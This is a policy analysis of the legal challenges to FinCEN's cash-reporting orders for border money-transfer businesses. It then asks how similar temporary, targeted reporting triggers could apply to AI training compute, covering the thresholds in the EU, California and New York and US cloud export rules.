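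Judge Kenneth Lee, who dissented, objected that Sammartino had assumed the memo came first and then found it inadequate. He thought she should decide when FinCEN wrote the memo before an appeals court relied on the answer. This is a fair criticism, although Sammartino had also written that the record gave "no clear indication" that FinCEN had considered anything beforehand. This defect is the easiest to fix, because a dated, approved cost estimate would satisfy this part of the ruling, but a measure that is really a general rule would still not qualify as an order.

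### Would the order have closed the shop?

Lee disagreed mainly about harm. He accepted that the businesses "may well prevail on the merits", so no judge on the panel defended FinCEN's claim that the measure was an order.

He pointed out that minimum wages, safety standards and environmental laws all cost businesses money, and courts almost never suspend a policy for that reason. To prove irreparable harm, he argued, Novedades had to show that it would probably close before the case ended. That depended on its revenue as well as its costs, but Novedades had not told the court what a new employee would cost, what the shop earned, or how much it could raise its fees. If the shop made $250,000 a year, hiring someone for $50,000 would hurt but would not close it.

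The figures in the case support Lee's position more strongly than he noted. Novedades handled 2,200 to 2,500 transactions a month. Its lawyers argued that the shop would still have nearly five hours of extra work a day even if software cut each report to four minutes. At 2,300 transactions, that is about 153 hours a month, or roughly $3,060 at $20 an hour. With the software, at up to $3,700 a month, the total comes to just under $3 a transaction, about 1 percent of a $300 transfer. Escobar, the owner, said she was considering raising her prices. But this calculation excludes the time spent explaining the order and assumes no customers leave.

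Escobar had said that many did. Lee noticed that her figure of 50 to 60 percent referred only to customers "we explained the requirement to". If the shop served 500 people that week and explained the order to 100, it lost 50 to 60 of them, or 10 to 12 percent of its customers. Some might have come back once they understood the form or got tired of driving elsewhere.

The majority replied that a business seeking a preliminary injunction does not need the evidence it would need at trial. The government had conceded that there was evidence of harm that had "gone beyond any speculation", and the government had offered no evidence that higher prices would save the shop. Koh also held that losing customers and goodwill can be irreparable even if the business survives. Lee thought such losses were irreparable only if they threatened the business's existence.

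Lee was right that the evidence was thin, but appeals judges can overturn a trial judge's factual findings only if those findings are clearly wrong. The government's concession made that hard to show. The government also had trouble showing that the injunction would harm the public, because it had described the reports as data that might be useful later and had not explained why other investigative tools would be inadequate.

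The $200 order ended ten months before the court ruled. The later orders exempt businesses protected by an injunction against the first, so in practice the ruling kept Novedades exempt from a $1,000 threshold, which would require far fewer reports than the $200 one. The majority did not decide whether that smaller burden would threaten the shop. The government had insisted that only the first order was before the court.

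### Who the injunction protects

The government wanted the injunction to cover only Novedades and its owner. Sammartino had applied it to every covered business in her district, San Diego and Imperial Counties. She did not extend it further because she thought other courts should have a chance to consider the question.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the injunction's district-wide scope. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court had sharply limited injunctions that protect people who have not sued, but it left open what courts may do under the Administrative Procedure Act. Koh held that the Act lets a court postpone an unlawful measure even nationwide, so Sammartino had the power to block this one across the district.

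The decision's reasoning applies more widely than the injunction. The McDermott law firm's note *Ninth Circuit affirms injunction against FinCEN Border GTO* (2026) explains that the decision is binding precedent throughout the Ninth Circuit. Sammartino's injunction does not protect a business in Arizona, but that business could ask its own federal court for an injunction and rely on Koh's opinion.

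### The Texas judges on ZIP codes and $200

The San Antonio case began before FinCEN's order took effect. Judge Fred Biery of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas agreed in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that FinCEN's order was probably a rule. He compared it to "using a blunderbuss to target a fly" and examined the agency's choice of area and threshold more closely than the appeals court did.

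FinCEN had chosen ZIP codes near the border or a crossing, and ones with many reports of cash transactions above $10,000 relative to their population. It ranked ZIP codes within each county, and the resulting list included places with very different reporting rates, as these examples from Biery's opinion show. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| ZIP code and county | Cash reports in 2024 | Population | Reports per 1,000 people |
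|---|---|---|---|
| 79903, El Paso | 2,414 | 16,425 | 147 |
| 78557, Hidalgo | 1,253 | 13,986 | 90 |
| 78521, Cameron | 1,164 | 88,708 | 13 |
| 78046, Webb | 46 | 71,956 | 0.6 |
| 78852, Maverick | 25 | 56,712 | 0.4 |

The Maverick County ZIP code has two border crossings. The only reason FinCEN gave for the Webb County ZIP code was that it had the fifth-highest rate in the county, although the rate in ZIP code 79903 was about 230 times as high. Ranking ZIP codes within each county will always produce a "high" one, even where there are hardly any reports.

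Biery doubted that the rates meant much. Tourists and shoppers change money near border crossings, so businesses there handle a lot of cash whether or not cartels use them. FinCEN had no evidence of more prosecutions in the chosen ZIP codes, and it had not considered how easily a launderer could use a business in a nearby one.

FinCEN had written that a $200 threshold would catch nearly all the cash transactions cartels might split up, while leaving out trivial amounts. The government admitted that the threshold would also catch nearly all legitimate cash transactions. One business expected its reports to rise from 31 to 7,276 a month. Biery asked why FinCEN had not chosen $199 or $198, but that objection applies to any threshold, and courts usually let agencies choose one. His better point was that FinCEN had no estimate of how many small transactions were criminal. The government also conceded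 that it had no real information on whether FinCEN could use all the new reports.

Biery's claim that no "self-respecting drug cartel" would launder millions in $200 pieces is weaker, because enough money mules could do it together, and New York launderers had moved large amounts in small transfers in 1996. He made a stronger point when he asked why the order covered visitors who changed pesos into dollars to shop in Texas. He said he had never heard of anyone laundering money in that direction.

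His injunction protected only the plaintiffs, because the Supreme Court had not yet decided *CASA*. Two El Paso businesses then brought their own case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Valuta Corporation, Inc. v. Financial Crimes Enforcement Network* summarizes. Judge Leon Schydlower blocked enforcement against them in June 2025, stressing that FinCEN had ignored how easily cartels could cross into uncovered ZIP codes. He granted a preliminary injunction in July. In October, after FinCEN had raised the threshold to $1,000, he issued an opinion adopting Biery's reasoning. The businesses also asked to represent all money services businesses in the covered ZIP codes that were not already suing, but Schydlower's injunction named only the two plaintiffs.

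### Privacy and the customers

Biery went further than the California courts by finding that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. The government's main defense was *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the $10,000 reporting requirement. Biery replied that the Court had relied on that requirement's coverage of "abnormally large" transactions across the whole country, while the order's $200 threshold covers ordinary transactions at one kind of business in selected places.

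The customers' Fourth Amendment claim is harder to support. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people have no Fourth Amendment protection for records their bank keeps about them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend that reasoning to the location records phone companies keep. Biery thought *Carpenter* justified similar caution about a form that collects a customer's Social Security number, occupation and address for an everyday payment. But phone location records can reveal nearly everywhere a person has been, which was central to *Carpenter*. A report on one cash transaction reveals much less and closely resembles the bank records in *Miller*. A higher court could easily disagree with Biery on this point while accepting the rest of his ruling.

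Sammartino and the Ninth Circuit did not decide the Fourth Amendment claim because they had already ruled for Novedades on other grounds. The privacy blog Papers, Please! (2026) complained that neither court had addressed the rights of the customers whose transactions the government would see. The opinion mentions customers mainly because losing them counted as harm to the shop. If FinCEN reissued the requirement after taking comments, those customers would still not know whether the Constitution protects them.

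Other claims remain open. The Texas businesses argued that the order violated equal protection by singling out mostly Hispanic border communities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*. They also argued that Congress had given FinCEN lawmaking power without any real standard for using it. Biery postponed that question. Koh's narrower reading of "order" would reduce the problem, since FinCEN could no longer use section 5326 to regulate an entire industry.

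### Speed, secrecy and renewals

The government's best argument is that notice and comment would defeat the purpose of these orders, because a launderer who read the proposal could move the money before the order began. Congress originally limited the orders to 60 days and made them secret by default, which makes little sense if FinCEN must first publish a proposal and wait months for comments. In the Texas case, the government pointed out that a confidential order could not go through notice and comment.

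Biery thought the secrecy argument favored the businesses instead. He reasoned that a confidential order would go to specific parties as part of a specific investigation. But FinCEN published the border order in the Federal Register a month before it took effect, which gave launderers time to prepare and businesses no formal chance to comment. Koh added that the Administrative Procedure Act allows a later law to remove its requirements only if the law does so expressly, and section 5326 does not mention notice and comment.

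The need for speed is a better reason to skip comments on a first order than on a renewal. FinCEN knows when each order will expire, so it could issue one immediately and ask for comments on its replacement. In the 18 months after the first border order, it issued three more versions. It took about six months to finalize its proposed real-estate rule, roughly the life of a single order. These timelines weaken the claim that comments are impossible, especially for a program that FinCEN keeps renewing.

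It does not fully answer the government. Displacement can change within weeks where reports are needed, and a proposal based on spring cash flows may be out of date by autumn. A short emergency measure followed by a proper rule would deal with much of this problem, and the good-cause exception exists for such emergencies. But under the Ninth Circuit's reading, FinCEN would have to issue even the emergency measure under section 5313, unless it could direct an order at specific businesses.

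### The appeals that remain

The government appealed Biery's decision to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, and the businesses also appealed, seeking broader protection. The court heard arguments on 3 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Grilled on Reporting Order Targeting Border Businesses* (2025), the judges seemed inclined to keep blocking the order. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod suggested that the choice of area was "random" and said, "There are zip codes five minutes away that are not picked."

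The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no Fifth Circuit decision as of 29 August 2026, and none appears to have followed. The El Paso appeal is on hold until that case ends. The government has somewhat better precedents in the Fifth Circuit, which decided the stockyard case and a second case holding that an investigative demand was not a rule. Koh distinguished both because they involved specific companies. But the Fifth Circuit has also held that a measure setting out general methods for gathering information was a rule, which favors the businesses.

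It is unclear whether the government asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the San Diego case or asked the Supreme Court to take it. The usual deadlines were in late August and mid-October 2026, although the Supreme Court can grant extra time. A Fifth Circuit decision for the government would create a conflict between the two courts and make Supreme Court review more likely. A decision for the businesses would threaten the current order, which mostly covers Texas.

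In the Institute for Justice's *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026), Andrew Ward, one of the businesses' lawyers, called the smaller area of the September 2026 order "progress". The title overstates the result, because the court found only that the first order was likely to be unlawful and has not ruled on the order FinCEN renewed.

### Which earlier orders would survive?

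No court has applied Koh's reasoning to the earlier orders. The last column below is therefore an inference, except for the border order.

| Order | Who had to report | Evidence about those businesses | Order or rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houston, 1991 | One money transmitter | An informant's evidence and a search warrant | Order |
| New York, 1996 | 12 chosen transmitters and their agents | Unusually large transfers; convictions of some agents | Probably an order |
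| Los Angeles, 2014 | Every shop of certain kinds in about a square mile | Raids and charges against some shops | Probably a rule |
| Real estate, later versions | Every title insurer | No suspicion of the insurers | Probably a rule |
| Border, 2025 | Every money services business in 30 ZIP codes | None specific to each business | Likely a rule, as the court held |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Every bank and money transmitter in two counties | Investigations of four transmitters | Probably a rule |

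Naming the businesses would help FinCEN most, but names alone would probably not be enough. FinCEN could look up every registered money services business in a ZIP code and send each one an order. Those businesses would no longer be "unnamed", but FinCEN would still have no facts about most of them. The Houston order had stronger evidence behind it. After an informant reported wrongdoing at one transmitter, Continental, the order required it to report transfers above $100, an even lower threshold than the border order's. The threshold does not determine whether a measure is an order or a rule, though a low one makes it more important to consider the cost.

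The New York order is a closer case, because it also bound hundreds of agents whom nobody had accused. FinCEN could argue that the transmitters were responsible for their agents, but a court might still want evidence about more of the agents.

A request from prosecutors or police would not turn a rule into an order. The U.S. Attorney asked for the Los Angeles order, and it still covered shops by category. But a request usually comes with names, dates and case files, which FinCEN could use to justify an order against particular firms. Careful findings about a neighborhood would help less in showing that a measure is an order, because Koh wanted facts about the businesses. Such findings would help FinCEN show that its choice of area was not arbitrary, especially if it also explained why it excluded neighboring ZIP codes.

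The orders that courts are most likely to uphold may also be the easiest to avoid. If only a few firms have to report, a customer can go to one that doesn't. Keeping the order secret helps only until customers notice the new questions. Launderers in New York do not seem to have switched firms in 1996, but FinCEN could not count on that happening again.

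## Reporting triggers for computing power and who can change them

The outcome of the border cases depended on whether FinCEN could lower a threshold without first asking for comments. Laws that place duties on AI developers once they use a set amount of computing power differ widely on how that amount can be changed. In California, only the legislature can change it. The US Commerce Department put a new threshold into effect in November 2026, within days of releasing it, and invited comments afterwards.

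### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) on 100,000 accelerators, the specialized chips that do this work. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 percent of that:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁶

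This cluster would pass 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, in about three days, and 10²⁶, California's threshold, in 29.

Training compute appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer can do this calculation before training starts. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the officials who review the state's definitions to consider whether developers can tell early that a law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on the first two. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, and Pinsent Masons notes that the EU's AI Act relies on this planning when it expects them to know beforehand that they will cross the threshold. Verification is harder for outsiders because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but not necessarily what the customer did with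 them.

The total also depends on what counts as training. The European Commission's *Recital 111* includes the compute used to generate artificial training data. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't mention such data but counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning has therefore exceeded 10²⁶.

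### Triggers for developers

| Measure | Status | Trigger | Main reports to government | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for biological models; clusters of 10²⁰ a second | Training plans, security and test results, to Commerce | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ operations | Notice of a covered model, to the European Commission | European Commission, subject to veto |
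| California | In force | 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | Legislature |
| New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Ownership details and safety incidents, to the Department of Financial Services | Probably only the legislature |

The American order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), was the most flexible. It required the Secretary of Commerce to replace its initial thresholds and then update them regularly, after consulting four other officials. It set no procedure or minimum wait.

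Its triggers already varied by type of model. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was a thousandth of the general one, presumably because a fairly small model of this kind could help someone design a dangerous organism. The third trigger applied to owners of large computing clusters, whether or not they were training anything. The 100,000 accelerators in the example have a combined maximum speed of exactly 10²⁰ operations a second, which was the limit for clusters.

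Presidents acting alone both created and ended these duties. A 2026 notice in the Federal Register confirms that President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

In the EU, a model that crosses the 10²⁵ threshold is only presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk, which brings extra safety duties. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The provider can then try to show that the model's actual capabilities do not justify the label, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is equally capable. An error in setting the threshold therefore matters less than it would in a law that relied on the threshold alone.

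Article 51 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act lets the European Commission change the threshold by delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new legislative vote. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments normally have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet, and the Act still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

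Crossing California's threshold doesn't in itself require a developer to report to the state. The developer must publish basic information about a model when releasing it, and must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety procedures and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A smaller developer could train a model above 10²⁶ operations and keep it for its own use without telling the state anything, unless there was a critical safety incident. As with the Los Angeles shops, a lack of reports would not show whether such a developer was obeying the law.

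An earlier draft would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that these changes need the legislature's approval. The legislature has no deadline to act. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as a safeguard against the law gradually covering more companies than lawmakers intended, though it works only if the legislature acts on the recommendations.

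New York largely adopted California's definitions when it amended its law in March 2026, but it also requires large developers to give the state their identity, contact details and, if privately held, their ownership before they develop, deploy or operate a covered model there. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* adds that these developers must help pay for the state's supervision and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

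Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York department's rulemaking power as broad. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* says the power is to "implement" the law. That probably does not include changing a number the legislature wrote into the law. The department could more easily decide how developers should count their operations, which might matter nearly as much as changing the number.

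Before it was amended, New York's law had a second trigger, set in dollars. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it applied to distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. Developers train these models on the output of a larger model to get similar abilities with much less computation, so a single threshold for total operations could easily miss them.

### The cloud proposal of 2024

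Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud provider may be able to report a training run that the developer would rather hide. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed a rule for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required them to collect identifying information from all customers and verify the identity of foreign ones. For a corporate customer, these requirements would also have covered anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company, the same threshold as in the real-estate orders, or who exercised substantial control over it.

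Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when they knew that a transaction could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. The proposal left the technical definition of such a model to the Secretary of Commerce, who would publish updates in the Federal Register as "binding interpretations" of the rule. Agencies can ordinarily issue interpretations without notice and comment, so the secretary might have been able to change the computing threshold in days. Until the first update, the 2023 order set a default of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second.

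The proposal also let the secretary target a country or a particular foreign person. If there were "reasonable grounds" to conclude that either was a significant source of malicious cyber activity through US cloud services, the secretary could restrict or ban the accounts involved. FinCEN must also have "reasonable grounds" before it issues a targeting order, but its orders require reports rather than cutting off access.

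Companies warned Commerce in 2021 that skilled attackers would get around identity checks and that foreign customers might switch to providers based abroad. The 2024 proposal did not treat a US provider's foreign subsidiaries as US providers, which left another way to avoid the checks.

Commerce does not appear to have finalized the rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. Revoking the 2023 order removed the basis for the AI reports, but a 2021 order on customer identification remains. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of Commerce's plans, includes a possible rule on data-center transactions but not the customer-identification rule.

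### The remote-access rule of 2026

Meanwhile, Chinese companies that could not legally buy the most advanced American chips were renting them in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. According to eeNews Europe, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill was meant to give Commerce clear power over such rentals, but it had not become law when Commerce acted.

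Commerce's interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a chip supplier needs a license if it knows a data center will provide more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" to a customer tied to China or another listed country. Data centers already providing that much had 90 days to get a license.

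The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. If each accelerator in the earlier example reaches its full speed with 16-bit numbers, it scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, and the trigger equals 750 accelerators. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2 percent of California's threshold. An American company could rent the same machines without anyone needing this license.

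The trigger is based on the capacity a customer can use, not the total operations in a training run, so the supplier doesn't need to know what the customer is training or for how long. A customer might still try something like structuring by renting 700 accelerators from each of several data centers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that linked sites count together. That makes it hard to split a single training run this way, but a customer could still run separate jobs at separate sites.

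The rule mainly requires licenses, but it also includes some reporting duties that vary by place and use. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a data center also avoids the license requirement if it serves a listed-country customer's commercial recommendation system, such as one that suggests products to shoppers, and someone reports the use to Commerce.

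The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Changing the 12 million figure would require amending the regulation, but that can be quick because US law exempts export controls from ordinary notice and comment. Commerce is taking comments until 18 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

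That speed may carry legal risk. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce previously said renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it supported the bill in Congress, apparently on the premise that it needed more authority. Commerce now claims that its 2023 rules already banned the practice, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If a court disagreed, Commerce's exemption from notice and comment would not help, just as FinCEN could not fix the border order by taking comments under the same section.

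The new rule also covers only data centers outside the United States. The 2024 proposal would have required identifying foreign customers of US data centers, and nothing has replaced that requirement. The Carnegie Endowment thinks that Chinese companies probably use US data centers too, but that most prefer those in other countries, where US agencies have less power to monitor them.

### Does a fixed number age too quickly?

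In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the compute threshold as a first filter. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm. Regulators can measure compute early and cheaply, then use closer tests to decide which models need safeguards. Heim and Koessler do not claim that a model above the threshold is dangerous or that one below it is safe.

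Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, doubts that compute thresholds will catch the right models for long. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, because better data and training methods let small models outperform larger, older ones.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take roughly 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, less than half the EU threshold. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time gives between 7 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

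An early example is V3, a model released in December 2024 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion of its parameters active for each token. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released a further-trained version that roughly matched a leading OpenAI model on mathematics and coding tests.

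Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most past efficiency gains came from methods that help much more at large scale, so small models had improved far more slowly than the usual estimates imply. If that continues, a fixed threshold will become outdated more slowly for developers with little compute than the eight-month figure suggests, though distillation gives them another way to catch up.

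Compute used after the original training run is a more serious problem for the filter. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had made GPT-5 the better model with less total training compute by putting more of its effort into reinforcement learning. California's and the EU's definitions count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but the total would still rank GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary.

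Neither definition counts the compute a model uses to answer questions once it is in service. A developer can often get better answers by letting a finished model reason for longer, which adds nothing to its training total. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this weakens rules based on training compute. Cluster triggers are less affected, since the same chips can train a model or run it.

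A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. A threshold tied to the largest training run so far would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. Hooker also favors thresholds that change with the field.

A moving threshold has drawbacks of its own. A developer could not be sure in advance whether it was covered, because that would depend on how much compute its competitors were using, often in secret. A model could also stop being covered because someone else had trained a larger one, even though the first model was no less dangerous than before.

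## Applying a temporary, targeted trigger to computing power

A government could keep its main compute threshold but set a lower one for chosen providers or customers for a few months, as the Treasury does with cash transactions. Researchers have proposed parts of such a scheme, and some borrowed explicitly from anti-money-laundering law.

### Proposals drawn from banking

US banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed a similar duty for US companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, an idea Microsoft had already raised. Providers would identify every customer whose use exceeded a set number of operations, along with the customer's beneficial owners. They would also tell the government about customers who matched a high-risk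 profile, such as those who had unexplained funding or requested far more compute than the leading models at the time had needed.

Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, so that the duty would apply to only a handful of developers. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might lower it if training became more efficient, or raise it if society learned to manage the risks better.

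*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan 2023), a comment to the Commerce Department two months later, came closer to a geographic order. Heim and Egan suggested that Commerce collect figures from cloud providers every six months on how much compute customers in each region were renting. A sharp rise in smaller rentals from one country might mean that developers there were splitting up training runs, or sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for a large one. Commerce could then tighten its controls. They argued that cloud access suits this kind of adjustment better than chip exports do, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while the government has no control over a chip once it has left the country.

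Both proposals describe standing arrangements. A temporary trigger for chosen customers goes beyond what they propose, so the settings and examples below are inferences from the Treasury's orders unless a source is cited.

### Translating the settings

| Setting | Treasury order | Possible version for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Area | ZIP codes, counties, border crossings | Data-center region, named providers, or a group of customers |
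| Business | Banks, shops, title insurers | Companies that rent out accelerators; owners of large clusters |
| Amount | Dollars | Operations, accelerator-hours or cluster size |
| Data | Customer, recipient, source of the money | Customer, beneficial owners, hours used, stated purpose |
| Duration | Up to 180 days | 180 days, counting some use from before the order |

An order covering data centers in one region would be even easier to avoid than the border order, which targeted businesses by ZIP code. A developer can rent machines in another region remotely, while someone who wants to cash a check has to visit a shop.

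Naming particular providers works better if few other providers have enough capacity. It would also fit the Ninth Circuit's view that an order should concern specific businesses, provided the government had evidence about each one. An order covering a group of customers, such as companies with owners in a given country, would still apply when those customers switched providers, but every provider would have to know who owned its customers. The six-monthly figures that Heim and Egan proposed could give officials better reasons for choosing a group than FinCEN had for choosing some of its ZIP codes.

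**Amount.** Cloud providers already bill by the hour, so a trigger in accelerator-hours would be the easiest to apply. The accelerator in the earlier example can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. In an hour, it performs

10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations

The table converts three totals on this basis. The price of $2 an hour is illustrative.

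| Operations | Accelerator-hours | Accelerators needed for 90 days | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 3,200 | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 32,000 | $139 million |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 208 million | 96,000 | $417 million |

A trigger measured in hours of chip use would quickly go out of date, because faster chips do more in an hour. Providers could correct for this by multiplying the hours by each chip's rated speed. A trigger based on cluster size would produce the earliest reports. A provider could report a customer with 3,200 accelerators on the first day of the rental, long before the total reached 10²⁵ operations, but it would also have to report someone who needed the machines only for a weekend.

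**Duration.** A 180-day order is long enough to cover a 90-day training run, but the run may already be under way when the order begins. If a developer using 25,000 accelerators has five days left, it will perform about 4.3 × 10²⁴ operations under the order, which is below a trigger of 10²⁵ even though the whole run is far larger. The trigger should therefore count a customer's use over the previous 180 days, including any days before the order began. Providers have billing records for that period, unlike the Los Angeles perfume shop, which could not identify its past customers.

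A customer's total compute also includes experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A customer who reaches 10²⁵ may therefore have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that.

### One run, four providers

Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and rents 100,000 accelerators for about 87 days. If one provider supplies them all and has to report customers who use more than 10²⁶ operations, the developer crosses the threshold on day 29. If the developer spreads the run evenly over four providers, each supplies 25,000 accelerators and performs 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so none of them has to report, although the whole run is three times the threshold.

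A temporary trigger of 10²⁵ would make all four report, since each would cross it after about 12 days. If they had 15 days to file, as businesses did under the first border order, the government would have all four reports by day 27, with 60 days of training left. To stay below the lower trigger, the developer would need at least 31 providers. That would be hard because the machines in a training run constantly exchange results. Egan and Heim note that developers prefer one large cluster with fast connections.

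Four separate reports would not reveal the run on their own, because each would describe a customer well below the main threshold who might be doing something quite ordinary. Someone has to add them up. The sum will be right only if the reports identify the same customer, which requires naming beneficial owners if the developer has rented through four different companies. Providers also have to keep updating their totals. If each reported only once, on crossing 10²⁵, the sum would be 4 × 10²⁵, still below the main threshold.

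A developer could instead use the providers one after another. For this reason, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) recommend in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers record the rate of use as well as the total. A customer who rented all 100,000 accelerators from one provider for 22 days would stop at about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations. But at that rate the customer would have reached 10²⁶ in another week, so a trigger based on the rate could still produce a report.

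Adding reports together can also mislead investigators. A company might run a chatbot with one provider, do research with another and process video with two more, and its total could reach 3 × 10²⁶ without any large training run. They would have to ask further questions. Heim and colleagues point out that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can help show whether machines in different places are working on the same job.

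Providers could compare their customer lists themselves, but US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can share. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that shows two parties which entries appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Two providers could learn that a customer near the threshold was using both of them. The method would miss a developer who used a different company name with each, unless the lists also included owners. A simpler option would be for providers to report to the government and let officials add up the amounts, as FinCEN does with cash reports.

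### Who else would cross 10²⁵?

Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less or far more computing power than the threshold they proposed. That was plausible for a threshold at the level of the largest models in 2023, but it is less certain for a threshold of 10²⁵ now that many companies run AI services for the public.

Cloud providers do not appear to publish how many customers use this much computing power, but their capacity limits the number. If the providers under an order had 500,000 accelerators like those in the example, all rented for 180 days, the accelerators would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in total.

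| Trigger | Most customers who could reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 31 |
| 10²⁵ | 311 |
| 10²⁴ | 3,110 |

The real numbers would be lower, because the largest customers use many times the trigger amount. Even 311 customers would be far fewer than the 700,000 reports that the border orders reportedly produced.

Many of those customers would not be training a model. A chatbot with 100 billion active parameters would use 10²⁵ operations in 180 days if it answered 56 million questions a day at 5,000 tokens each, based on a common estimate of two operations per parameter for each token. Heim and colleagues write that graphics and scientific work sometimes run on the same chips.

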